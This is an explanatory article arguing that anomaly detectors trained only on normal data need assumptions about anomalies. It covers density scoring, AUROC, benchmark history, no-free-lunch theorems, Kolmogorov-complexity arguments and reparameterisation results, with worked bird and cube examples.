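# The no-free-lunch principle in anomaly detection and the limits of scaling foundation models

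## What is anomaly detection, and why did larger pretrained models seem to solve it?

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that differ from normal data in a way that matters for the application. Banks use it to catch credit card fraud, factories to find faulty parts, and network operators to detect intrusions. Ordinary classification starts from labelled examples of every category, but in anomaly detection the training data usually contains no anomalies, because future manufacturing defects, for example, can't be photographed in advance. The designer therefore fits a detector to normal examples and hopes that anomalies will differ enough from them to be detected.

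Since about 2020 the best image detectors have relied on foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Scores on the standard tests rose so quickly that bigger models seemed like a way to build one detector for everything. The no-free-lunch principle is an objection to that hope. In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) argued that a detector which takes in more properties of its input becomes less sensitive to a deviation in any one of them, unless its designer can say which properties matter.

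### Rare and interesting

Suppose a detector's only data are a few thousand photographs of ordinary birds. The photographs differ in species, pose, background, light and other properties, which are called attributes. The detector is then given a photograph of a bird with a very long beak. Hoshen (2023) uses such birds as an example in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, and distinguishes two properties that the word "anomaly" tends to conflate. The new photograph is rare if few normal photographs resemble it, and interesting if somebody cares about the difference.

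An input $x$ is rare when $p(x)$, the probability density of the normal data, falls below a chosen threshold. Interestingness has no such mathematical definition. A photograph of a common sparrow in front of a bright purple wall is also rare, but it wouldn't interest an ornithologist.

Users also disagree about what counts as an anomaly. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical companies that look for anomalies in footage of cars. One wants to find new car models and the other unusual driving, so each company's anomalies are the other's false alarms. Both could start from the same normal footage, so the footage alone cannot determine which deviations count as anomalies. Determining that requires additional assumptions or information, which researchers call a prior, or guidance.

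### How a detector works

Most modern detectors compute rarity in three steps. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen, 2020) describes DN2, which is about the simplest version that works.

First, a pretrained model turns each image into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises it. Bergman and colleagues used a ResNet, a type of image network, already trained to classify the labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection. They kept the numbers that the network computes just before it picks a label. Images with similar content tend to get similar numbers. In the running example, each normal bird photograph becomes a point in a many-dimensional space, and the detector stores all the points.

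Next comes the score. For a new image $y$ with representation $f_y$, DN2 finds the $k$ stored points nearest to $f_y$ and averages their squared distances:

$$d(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{f \in N_k(f_y)} \lVert f - f_y \rVert^2$$

Here $N_k(f_y)$ is the set of those $k$ neighbours. Two neighbours usually gave the best results. A large $d(y)$ means the new photograph lies where normal photographs are sparse. This method is called density scoring because it uses distance to the neighbours as a proxy for low density.

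The main alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which summarises the normal data instead of storing it. In the label-free form that Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, write down, one computes the mean $\mu$ of the normal representations and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. (They also add a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$, to keep the calculation stable.) The score of a representation $z$ is

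$$S(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation against the usual spread in its direction. Suppose the representation held just two uncorrelated numbers, beak length with a standard deviation of 1 cm and background brightness with a standard deviation of 10 units. A beak 5 cm longer than average scores $5^2/1^2 = 25$. A background 10 units brighter than average scores only $10^2/10^2 = 1$, although its raw squared distance is four times as large (100 against 25). The Mahalanobis distance therefore corrects for units of measurement but not for relevance, so a background 50 units brighter than average also scores 25, the same as the long beak.

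Last, the user sets a threshold and treats everything that scores above it as an anomaly. With no example anomalies to tune the threshold on, the user usually chooses it by deciding how many false alarms are tolerable.

### Measuring a detector

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of anomalies it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. Suppose five normal bird photographs get scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and four anomalous ones get 2.5, 5, 7 and 8.

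| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 4.5 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 6.5 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms. A detector that flagged inputs at random would flag anomalies and normal inputs at the same rate at every threshold, so the gap between these two rates measures how much better the detector is than chance.

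To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other. It has a plainer meaning, which the appendix to *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) spells out: it is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. Chance gives 50% and a flawless detector gives 100%. The nine photographs above make 20 pairs of one anomaly and one normal image. The anomaly has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 80%. (Some authors, among them Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count normal inputs as the positives. That changes both rates but leaves the AUROC as it was.)

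A detector with a high AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones, because anomalies are rare. Suppose one photograph in a thousand is anomalous, and a detector flags 95% of anomalies and 5% of normal images. Out of 100,000 photographs, it would catch 95 of the 100 anomalies and raise 4,995 false alarms.

### Out-of-distribution detection

The neighbouring field of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs that come from a different distribution than the reference data, for example from an object class that those data do not contain. Yang and colleagues distinguish the fields mainly by the fact that anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group, while OOD detection usually accompanies a classifier, which might have to name 200 species of bird correctly and also reject a photograph of a squirrel. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) makes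 a similar distinction between anomaly detectors, which typically train on normal samples alone, and OOD detection, which involves labelled categories.

These terms are used less consistently in practice. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) calls a zebra among horses an anomaly, an improbable horse an "outlier" and a new breed of horse a "novelty". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an anomaly may come from a sparse region of the original distribution, without any shift. Anomalies and out-of-distribution inputs overlap but are not the same. The long-beaked bird may belong to the same population as the others and still be the anomaly the ornithologist wants. Photos of ordinary birds from a new camera are out of distribution, but she doesn't want them flagged.

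Foundation models have made the older definition harder to apply. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, which probably include examples of most everyday objects, so "out of distribution" (OOD) can hardly mean "new to the model". According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), researchers who work with CLIP now count an image as OOD when it belongs to none of the classes the user names, so the definition now depends partly on the user's list instead of the training data.

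Still, both fields compute a score from a representation and compare it with a threshold, and they use many of the same scores, so evidence about model size in one field is relevant to the other. OOD researchers grade their tests by difficulty. Far-OOD inputs are very different from the reference data, such as house numbers given to a model trained on animals, plants and household objects. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the reference data, such as a new breed of dog among known breeds, and are much harder to detect.

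### From pixels to pretrained features

If rarity means low density, the obvious method is to estimate the density of images directly from their pixels. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density for any image. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object such as dogs, ships and trucks, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean higher density. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. Glow therefore assigned a typical house number a vastly higher density than a typical picture of the kind it had been trained on.

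Two other families of generative model failed in the same way. Poor fit does not obviously explain the failure, since Glow still generated good samples. Li and colleagues attribute it to using $p(x)$ alone to decide whether $x$ comes from another source. That decision requires comparing the density of $x$ under the other source with its density under the normal data, and $p(x)$ gives only the latter.

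Other groups abandoned pixel densities and trained networks on the normal images alone. The most successful of these methods trained the network on a task such as predicting how far an image had been rotated. The network would do this less accurately on unfamiliar objects, so its errors served as the anomaly score. By 2019 the approach had reached an AUROC of about 90% on CIFAR-10.

In the CIFAR-10 test, one class, say dogs, counts as normal, and the detector learns only from dog pictures. At test time, pictures from the other nine classes are the anomalies. The experimenter repeats this for all ten classes and averages the results.

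DN2 scored 92.5% without any training on the normal images, beating the specialised methods. The margin was far wider in other tests. With a single bird species as the normal class and other species as anomalies, DN2 scored 95.2% against 64.4% for the best rotation method. It also won on aerial photographs (92.2% against 83.2%) and on microscope images of white blood cells (82.9% against 60.5%), which look nothing like ImageNet images. Blood cells have no right way up, which makes rotation methods less effective, so that comparison favours DN2 a little. Bergman and colleagues also tried ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers and found that deeper ones detected anomalies better, so anyone could improve the detector by swapping in a stronger network.

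Adapting the network to the normal data helped further. *PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) continues training a pretrained network so that it pulls the representations of normal images towards a common centre. However, the network can learn to map every image, including anomalies, to the same point. Stopping training early avoids this, as does penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for the original task. PANDA reached 96.2% on CIFAR-10. Two years later, Reiss and colleagues replaced the ResNet with DINO, a model trained on images without labels, and got 97.1% without adaptation and 98.4% with it.

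| Method on CIFAR-10 | Source of the representation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | raw pixels | 62.0% |
| Deep SVDD (2018) | normal images only | 64.8% |
| GEOM (2018) | normal images only | 86.0% |
| MHRot (2019) | normal images only | 90.1% |
| DN2 (2020) | pretrained on ImageNet | 92.5% |
| PANDA (2020) | pretrained, then adapted | 96.2% |
| Adapted DINO (2022) | pretrained, then adapted | 98.4% |

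Hoshen reports that scores rose from around 65% to nearly 99% in five years. Reiss and colleagues called the dataset "virtually solved" in 2022. Miyai and colleagues found in 2024 that research on detecting new object classes against a single normal class had slowed, partly because scores on the common tests had reached about 99%.

Factory inspection followed the same course. Its standard test, MVTec AD, covers 15 parts, each with photographs of flawless examples for training and a mixture of flawless and defective ones for testing. A defect may be only a thin scratch, which a summary of the whole image can miss. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with PatchCore, which cuts each image into small overlapping patches and stores the representations of the normal ones in a memory bank. It rates a new image by the patch farthest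 from anything in the bank. PatchCore scored 99.1% and misjudged 42 of the 1,725 test images at the best threshold. Finding that threshold requires labelled anomalies, which a real factory may not have. A combination of several networks reached 99.6%.

Scale does not explain the MVTec AD results well. Roth and colleagues reran two earlier methods, SPADE and PaDiM, with the same pretrained network that PatchCore used. SPADE scored 85.3%, PaDiM 95.4% and PatchCore 99.0%. Since the network was the same, the gain came from decisions about what to compare. One was to take features from the middle of the network, because the last layers were too specialised in the categories of ImageNet. These decisions reflect good assumptions about what factory defects look like.

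OOD detection offers cleaner evidence for scale. One hard near-OOD benchmark treats CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, as the reference data and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data. The best published AUROC on it had been about 85% until *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) raised it to 96% with a large pretrained image model fine-tuned on the labelled CIFAR-100 classes. The researchers scored roughly the same when they did the test by eye. Within one family of networks, going from a smaller to a larger model raised the Mahalanobis AUROC from 81.7% to 90.1%. With the two datasets swapped, the larger model did slightly worse, 94.6% against 95.5%.

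### Three versions of the scaling hypothesis

"Scaling will solve anomaly detection" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

The weakest version of the claim is that larger models help on average. If the scoring rule stays fixed while the model and its training data grow, the mean AUROC over a set of benchmarks goes up. Results from Bergman and colleagues and from Fort and colleagues support this, and Barkley and colleagues found the same trend in newer image and language models. Even Li and colleagues, who think that most OOD detection is misconceived, accept that bigger models and more pretraining reliably improve benchmark results, though they argue that scale alone leaves a gap. But an average can rise while a particular task gets worse. If nine benchmarks gain two points each and a tenth loses ten, the mean goes up by 0.8.

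A much stronger version says that one model can serve all tasks, so that a single representation with a standard score detects whatever a user regards as anomalous, given only that user's normal data. Roth and colleagues described their field's aim similarly, as systems that work on many tasks at once without handcrafting for each. Hoshen explains that the idea seemed reasonable in 2023 because one scaled-up model had matched or beaten specialised systems on nearly every benchmark in language processing. *Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (Ren, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviews several "generalist" detectors, which are meant to work on new datasets without retraining.

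The benchmark record supports this version less than it appears to. CIFAR-10 tests for one kind of deviation, a change of object class, which a network trained to tell ImageNet classes apart already detects well. MVTec AD tests mostly for local damage. Results on harder tests had been weaker all along. When Bergman and colleagues made nine CIFAR-10 classes normal and only the tenth anomalous, DN2 fell from 92.5% to 71.7%. In 2022 Reiss and colleagues took everyday street scenes and other photographs of vehicles as normal and made bicycles the anomaly. DINO, which had "virtually solved" CIFAR-10, scored 61.5%. Both results could mean that the representations were still too weak. Reiss and colleagues interpreted the bicycle result that way at the time, and someone who believes in scaling could agree with them.

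The last version of the claim is that, for any given task, a large enough model can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detection. In 2023, Reiss and colleagues argued against the tempting thought that detection can "improve indefinitely by increasing the scale of our networks". The claim does not follow from larger models helping on average, because performance can rise for years and then level off or fall. It also does not follow from one model serving all tasks, because that model could be adequate for every task and still stop improving. A benchmark at 99% is of little use for testing the claim, because a better model has almost no room to show an advantage.

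## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove about learning in general?

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen took the title of their 2023 paper from a family of theorems about machine learning in general, the best known of which date from the 1990s. The theorems prove something narrower than the claim they are often summarised as, that "no learning algorithm is better than any other". If that summary held for real tasks, a universal anomaly detector would be hopeless, and so would most of machine learning. Researchers still disagree about how much the theorems matter in practice.

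The theorems concern supervised learning, where a learner is any rule that takes some inputs with their correct labels and predicts the labels of other inputs.

### Averaging over all labellings

Suppose the world contains only four birds, A, B, C and D, and each either migrates (1) or does not (0). A learner receives the labels of A and B, both 1, and has to predict the labels of C and D. There are four possible pairs of labels for C and D. The table shows how many of the two predictions each of three learners gets right.

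| True labels of C and D | Learner predicts 1, 1 | Learner predicts 0, 0 | Learner predicts 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Predicting 1, 1 extends the pattern in A and B, and predicting 0, 0 reverses it. Averaged over all four completions, each strategy gets half its predictions right, as does any other strategy.

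Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the general count. With $n$ inputs, $k$ possible labels and $m$ inputs already seen, $k^{n-m}$ labellings agree with the examples. For any unseen input, each label is correct in exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of these labellings, so any prediction for that input is right in a fraction $1/k$ of them, or two of the four completions in the bird example.

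According to *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994), a learner's success in some situations comes with an equal amount of failure in others. Practitioners often choose between learners by cross-validation, which means holding back some labelled examples and keeping the learner that predicts them best. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the learner that predicts them worst. If every possible labelling counts equally, each method beats the other equally often.

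Counting all possible labelings equally makes the labels of seen inputs uninformative about the labels of unseen ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that someone who had seen a million 1s in a row would then have to consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. Objections to this assumption are nearly as old as the theorem. In 1995, Rao, Gordon and Spears replied in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* that Schaffer's law is true but relevant only in a uniformly random universe.

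### The worst case

Another theorem, in a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, does not average over tasks. Suppose a learner receives fewer labelled examples than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is some task that a perfect classifier could solve without error, but on which this learner has an error rate of at least 1/8, with probability at least 1/7 over the random choice of training examples. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) contains a computer-checked proof.

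The argument is short. In the form that Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, teaches it, one picks $2m$ inputs, makes them all equally likely, and labels each by tossing a coin. The learner sees at most $m$ of them. At least half remain unseen, and on those its predictions are wrong half the time, so its expected error is at least 1/4. That figure is an average over all the coin-toss labellings, and at least one labelling must be as bad as the average. Fix that one. The learner's error on it still depends on which examples it happens to receive. Let $q$ be the probability that the error is at least 1/8. Since the error never exceeds 1,

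$$\tfrac14 \le q\cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot\tfrac18, \quad\text{which gives}\quad q \ge \tfrac17.$$

The condition on the number of examples almost always holds in practice. The number of possible 32-by-32 colour images has about 7,400 digits, so no training set contains anywhere near half of them.

However, a different learner that always outputs the fixed labelling would solve the same task perfectly. Sutherland stresses that the hard task depends on both the learner and the number of examples. With more examples, the learner may be able to learn that task, but some other task will then be too hard for it. The hard labelling in the proof comes from labels chosen by coin toss, so the proof gives no reason to think that anyone would want to learn it.

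The proof also assumes that all inputs are equally likely. This is unrealistic, but it matters less than the assumption about labels, because *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) derives a version of the theorem for unevenly distributed inputs.

### Real data are compressible

Goldblum and colleagues make the strongest case that real labels are far from random. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, which is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs the string $x$. A string of a million 1s has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record.

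Most strings resemble the coin tosses because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of the strings of a given length have a program at least $k$ bits shorter than the string. For a saving of 20 bits, this limit is about one string in 500,000.

This gives a new way to prove a no-free-lunch theorem. A classifier provides a way to compress labels: store the classifier, and then store whatever corrections its predictions need. The better the predictions, the fewer the corrections. If the labels have no short description, then no short classifier can predict them well. Goldblum and colleagues show that for $n$ uniformly random labels from $C$ classes, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $p$ satisfies

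$$\frac{n\,(\ln C - \mathrm{CE}(p))}{\ln 2} \;\le\; c + \log_2\tfrac{1}{\delta} + 2\log_2 K(p) + K(p)$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}(p)$ is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Lower is better, and guessing evenly among the $C$ classes gives a cross-entropy of $\ln C$. $K(p)$ is the length of the classifier in bits, and $c$ is a small constant that depends on the programming language. The left side is the number of bits the classifier saves on the labels compared with guessing, so the classifier can save little more than its own length.

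With two classes, guessing gives a cross-entropy of 0.693. A classifier a million bits long predicting 100 million random labels can't get below about 0.686. With only a million labels, the bound rules nothing out, because the classifier is long enough to store them all, which is the only way to fit random labels. The theorem applies even to the labels the classifier was trained on, whereas Wolpert's applies only to unseen inputs.

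Real data violate the theorem's assumption by a wide margin. An ordinary compression program shrank a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 MB, but only to 837 MB after the data were randomly shuffled. Goldblum and colleagues used small trained networks to compress labels. On most of the tables they tried, the network and the corrections to its predictions together took much less space than the raw labels. Convolutional networks, which are built for images, did the same for the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

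Their more surprising experiment gave convolutional networks data of the wrong kind. They took tables about matters such as airline delays and advertising clicks, and turned each row into an "image" with one pixel per feature. A convolutional network assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which is meaningless here. The networks predicted the labels well anyway. To explain why, Goldblum and colleagues used a standard bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

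$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K_p(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $K_p(h)$ is, roughly, the length of the shortest description of the trained network $h$ and $n$ is the number of training examples. If a network compresses to 10,000 bits and has a million training examples, its test error exceeds its training error by at most about 6 percentage points, with 99% probability. For the tables, bounds of this type accounted for most of the networks' performance. The networks had found simple rules, and simple rules were enough.

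GPT-3, a language model from 2020, showed a similar preference for simplicity. The researchers generated number sequences from small arithmetic formulas, such as $(2+i)\times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did.

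They also report that language models prefer simplicity before any training, but their evidence is clear only for very short sequences. Untrained models showed a clear preference in a test with sequences of ten bits. For binary sequences of length 100, complexity (on a scale based on repetition) averaged 98.36 for random sequences and about 98.0 for sequences from untrained GPT-2 models. With 100,000 sequences per model, that difference is statistically reliable, but it is tiny. After training, the averages were between 46 and 61, so nearly all of the preference on these longer sequences came from training data.

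From all this Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one learner can handle many real tasks if it can represent complicated rules but prefers simple ones. They built a small example from two image networks. GoogLeNet, the smaller one, classified 93.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 69.8% of those in the much bigger ImageNet collection. ViT-B/16, the larger one, managed 72.0% and 81.1%. A weighted combination, with a penalty for relying on the larger network, scored 93.9% and 81.1%. (On CIFAR-100 the combination did about three points worse than GoogLeNet alone.)

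This seems right as a reply to the popular summary of the theorems. Wolpert's and Schaffer's results do not rule out a single model that does well on every task people care about, because those tasks are a tiny and very unusual fraction of all labellings. The theorems do prove that such a model must succeed because of some assumption that fits those tasks.

### Simple in which language?

Philosophers and theorists have since questioned that assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues, who accept much of the reply, ask what the complexity is low relative to, and why one should expect it to be low. Suppose an unknown function maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and its values at 4, 8 and 11 are 4, 8 and 11. Two functions that fit these examples are $f(x)=x$, which gives $f(0)=0$, and the remainder when $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ is divided by 19, which gives $f(0)=9$. Most people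 find the first simpler, but the second could have the shorter program in a programming language that had the cubic as a built-in command.

The past success of the usual notion of simplicity does not show that it will work on the next learning problem, unless one assumes some connection between the problems. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the counting argument again, with each past problem as an example and the next problem as the unseen case. The result holds whether a designer builds a preference into a model or the model acquires it in training, as GPT-2 mostly did.

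Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, find a gap in the argument from simplicity. The theorems in classical learning theory that link simplicity to reliable prediction concern whole classes of rules. If a class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, then a rule from it that fits the training data well will probably do about as well on new data, however complicated the rule is. Newer explanations of deep learning rely on the simplicity of the individual rule that the network learns, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. Bounds like the one above do apply to individual rules, but they are tight only if the rules that fit the data are short in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the world. The assumption may not always hold, and they cite Teney and colleagues (2025), who argue that standard networks'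 preference for simplicity suits image classification but not tabular data.

A learner that weights some rules above others, instead of excluding rules outright, is not universal either. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that an analogous no-free-lunch result holds for such learners, and that choosing the weights already amounts to choosing what counts as simple.

Solomonoff induction, the most ambitious attempt at a universal predictor, combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run it, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why no computable method could be universal in its place. For any computable predictor of a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can construct a sequence by calculating the predictor's forecast at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of at most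 one half. This sequence follows a computable rule that the predictor never learns.

Ebtekar and colleagues nevertheless defend Solomonoff induction as an ideal. They measure a program's length relative to all the information the predictor can already look up, so a program counts as simple if it is short given that information. They prove that another method can do substantially better only if its code contains extra information about the data. More recently, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) supports the claim that networks prefer simplicity. It argues that keeping a network's weights small, a routine part of training, already acts as a strong preference for short programs, though it acknowledges that Solomonoff's theory depends on the choice of language.

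These critics don't dispute that large models work on a wide range of tasks, but they argue that every explanation so far assumes something about which tasks will come up. For most of supervised learning, this worry is more philosophical than practical, because labelled test data soon show whether the assumption was good.

### The missing labels

Anomaly detection, however, usually lacks those labels. Goldblum and colleagues do not extend their argument to it, and they explicitly treat how models handle out-of-distribution inputs as a separate question.

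In their account, labelled examples eliminate most of the simple rules, and a preference for simplicity selects among the rest. A detector fitted only to normal data has, in effect, a training set in which every label is the same. The simplest rule that fits is "everything is normal", which never flags anything.

Density scoring avoids this outcome by assuming that rare inputs are the anomalies. A model that has learned the regularities of bird photographs can then judge better which photographs are rare. But "the beak is unusually long" and "the background is purple" are both short rules, so a preference for simplicity does not pick out the one that interests the ornithologist. If she had labelled anomalies, she could use cross-validation to choose between them. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that 20,000 labelled examples are enough to choose among 100 million models, with a 99% probability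 that validation and test error differ by less than 3.4 percentage points. But she has no labelled anomalies, and although the structure that real datasets share can help a model learn what normal birds look like, it may not determine which departures from normal matter.

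## Why can no detector catch every kind of anomaly?

Normal data contain no information about how anomalies are distributed. A detector fitted only to normal data must therefore assume something about anomalies, and it will do badly on those that violate the assumption. Several theorems make this precise, and some also establish which assumptions would be enough.

### The missing half of the ratio

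Suppose the designer knew the distributions of both normal inputs and anomalies. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem from 1933, gives the best possible detector for that case. It scores each input by the likelihood ratio

$$\mathrm{LR}(x)=\frac{p(x\mid \text{anomaly})}{p(x\mid \text{normal})}$$

and flags every input whose ratio exceeds a threshold. No other detector with the same false positive rate has a higher true positive rate. Because this holds at every false positive rate, the likelihood ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC, as Zhang and Wischik (2022) point out in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*.

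Density scoring uses only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. It ranks inputs in the same order as the full ratio if the numerator is constant, meaning that anomalies are spread evenly over all possible inputs. Zhang and Wischik credit Christopher Bishop with proposing this interpretation in 1994. The assumption that anomalies are evenly spread remains common, and *BAAF* (2026), which presents a method for finding anomalies in images, lists it as a standard assumption.

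The best detector depends on how the anomalies are distributed. Suppose normal inputs are single numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If anomalies have the same mean but a standard deviation of 10, most of them lie far from 0, where normal inputs are sparse, and density scoring has an AUROC of 93.7%. Zhang and Wischik consider the opposite case, in which anomalies cluster tightly around 0. If the anomalies have a standard deviation of 0.1, the AUROC of density scoring falls to 6.3%. The best detector then flags the values closest to 0 and has an AUROC of 93.7%. The normal data are identical in both cases, so a designer could not choose the right detector from normal data alone, however much was available.

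Anomalies sometimes form clusters. A faulty machine may produce the same defect repeatedly, and if unlabelled examples of it are in the training data, they form a dense region of their own. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives this as a situation where density-based detectors can fail.

Many alternatives to density scoring are likelihood ratios with a different guess about how anomalies are distributed in the numerator. One popular score corrects an image's density for how well a compression program compresses it. According to Zhang and Wischik, this amounts to assuming that more compressible anomalies are more probable. That may be a better guess than assuming anomalies are spread evenly, but no one can confirm it from the normal data.

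A wrong model of the normal data can therefore detect anomalies better than a perfect one. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) demonstrates this. The researchers treated the image generator Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, as the true source of normal images, so they knew the normal density exactly. They then briefly trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 images generated by the first. With photographs of celebrities as the anomalies, the exact density reached an AUROC of 96%, and the smaller model reached 98%, because its errors happened to lower the density of the faces more than that of the normal images.

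### A hundred kinds of photograph

In the simplest case, suppose we sort the normal bird photographs into ten bands by beak length and ten by background brightness, with a tenth of the photographs in each band. If the two attributes vary independently, each of the 100 resulting cells contains 1% of the normal photographs. A detector that flags five of the cells therefore has a false positive rate of 5%.

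Now suppose that some type of anomaly falls entirely within one cell, and that the designer doesn't know which. The detector catches all of these anomalies if it flags that cell and none of them otherwise. Its average true positive rate over the 100 possibilities is

$$\frac{5\times 100\% + 95\times 0\%}{100} = 5\%.$$

This is the same as the false positive rate, whichever five cells the designer chose. On average, every such detector does exactly as well as flagging photographs at random. More normal data or a larger model would not help, because the example already assumes the designer knows the normal distribution perfectly.

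Information about the anomalies does help. If the ornithologist says she wants birds with very long beaks, the anomaly must be in one of the ten cells in the top band. Flagging any five of those cells keeps the false positive rate at 5% but raises the average true positive rate to 50%.

The result depends on all cells being equally common. Suppose 50 cells contain 99% of the normal photographs and the other 50 share the remaining 1%. Density scoring that flags the 50 rare cells has a false positive rate of 1%. If the anomaly is equally likely to be in any cell, its average true positive rate is 50%, far above the 1% expected by chance. But the designer chose the cells, and could just as well have merged the 50 rare ones into a single cell and divided the remaining photographs into 99 cells of 1% each. The same detector, applied to the same photographs, would then flag one cell out of 100,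 and its average true positive rate would be 1%, no better than chance.

### Length, area or volume

The same problem arises without any cells. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that an input's density depends on how one describes the input, even when the descriptions contain the same information.

Suppose a factory makes small cubes with sides between 0 and 1 cm, and the density of the side length $x$ is $p(x)=2x$, so small cubes are rare. An inspector could record each cube's side, the area of one face or its volume. Any of the three numbers determines the other two. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of a new quantity $z=f(x)$:

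$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

The derivative $f'(x)$ measures how much $f$ stretches the scale near $x$. Where it stretches the scale, the same probability is spread over more room and the density falls. (With several variables, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives takes the place of $f'(x)$.)

| Recorded quantity | Density | For a cube with a 0.1 cm side | For a cube with a 0.9 cm side |
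|---|---|---|---|
| Side, $x$ | $2x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Face area, $x^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Volume, $x^3$ | $2/(3x)$ | 6.7 | 0.74 |

Suppose three inspectors each have a perfect density model of the same cubes. The one who records side lengths will conclude that the small cubes are anomalous, and the one who records volumes will conclude that the large ones are. The one who records face areas cannot use density scores to distinguish any cube from any other.

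The face area gives a uniform density because $x^2$ is also the share of cubes with a side shorter than $x$. Replacing each value by its percentile makes any continuous one-dimensional distribution uniform. For inputs with many dimensions, one converts the first coordinate, then the second given the first, and so on. Le Lan and Dinh apply this to any density that is positive throughout a convex region (one without dents or holes). The conversion is invertible, so it loses no information, yet afterwards every input has the same density.

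They also prove two stronger results. First, changing only one coordinate can give the inputs almost any ranking by density. Second, in two or more dimensions, a normal input and an anomaly can be made to swap densities without changing the overall distribution. Several methods train a network to give its representations a standard bell-shaped distribution, but the second result means that even perfect success would not show which inputs are anomalous.

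Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the problem with an image in which nearly all pixels are shades of black and a few are white. Most people would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but a density score picks out one particular dark grey. The white pixels have the same density as the black ones because they all fall within a tiny range of colours, while the black ones are spread over a range a thousand times larger.

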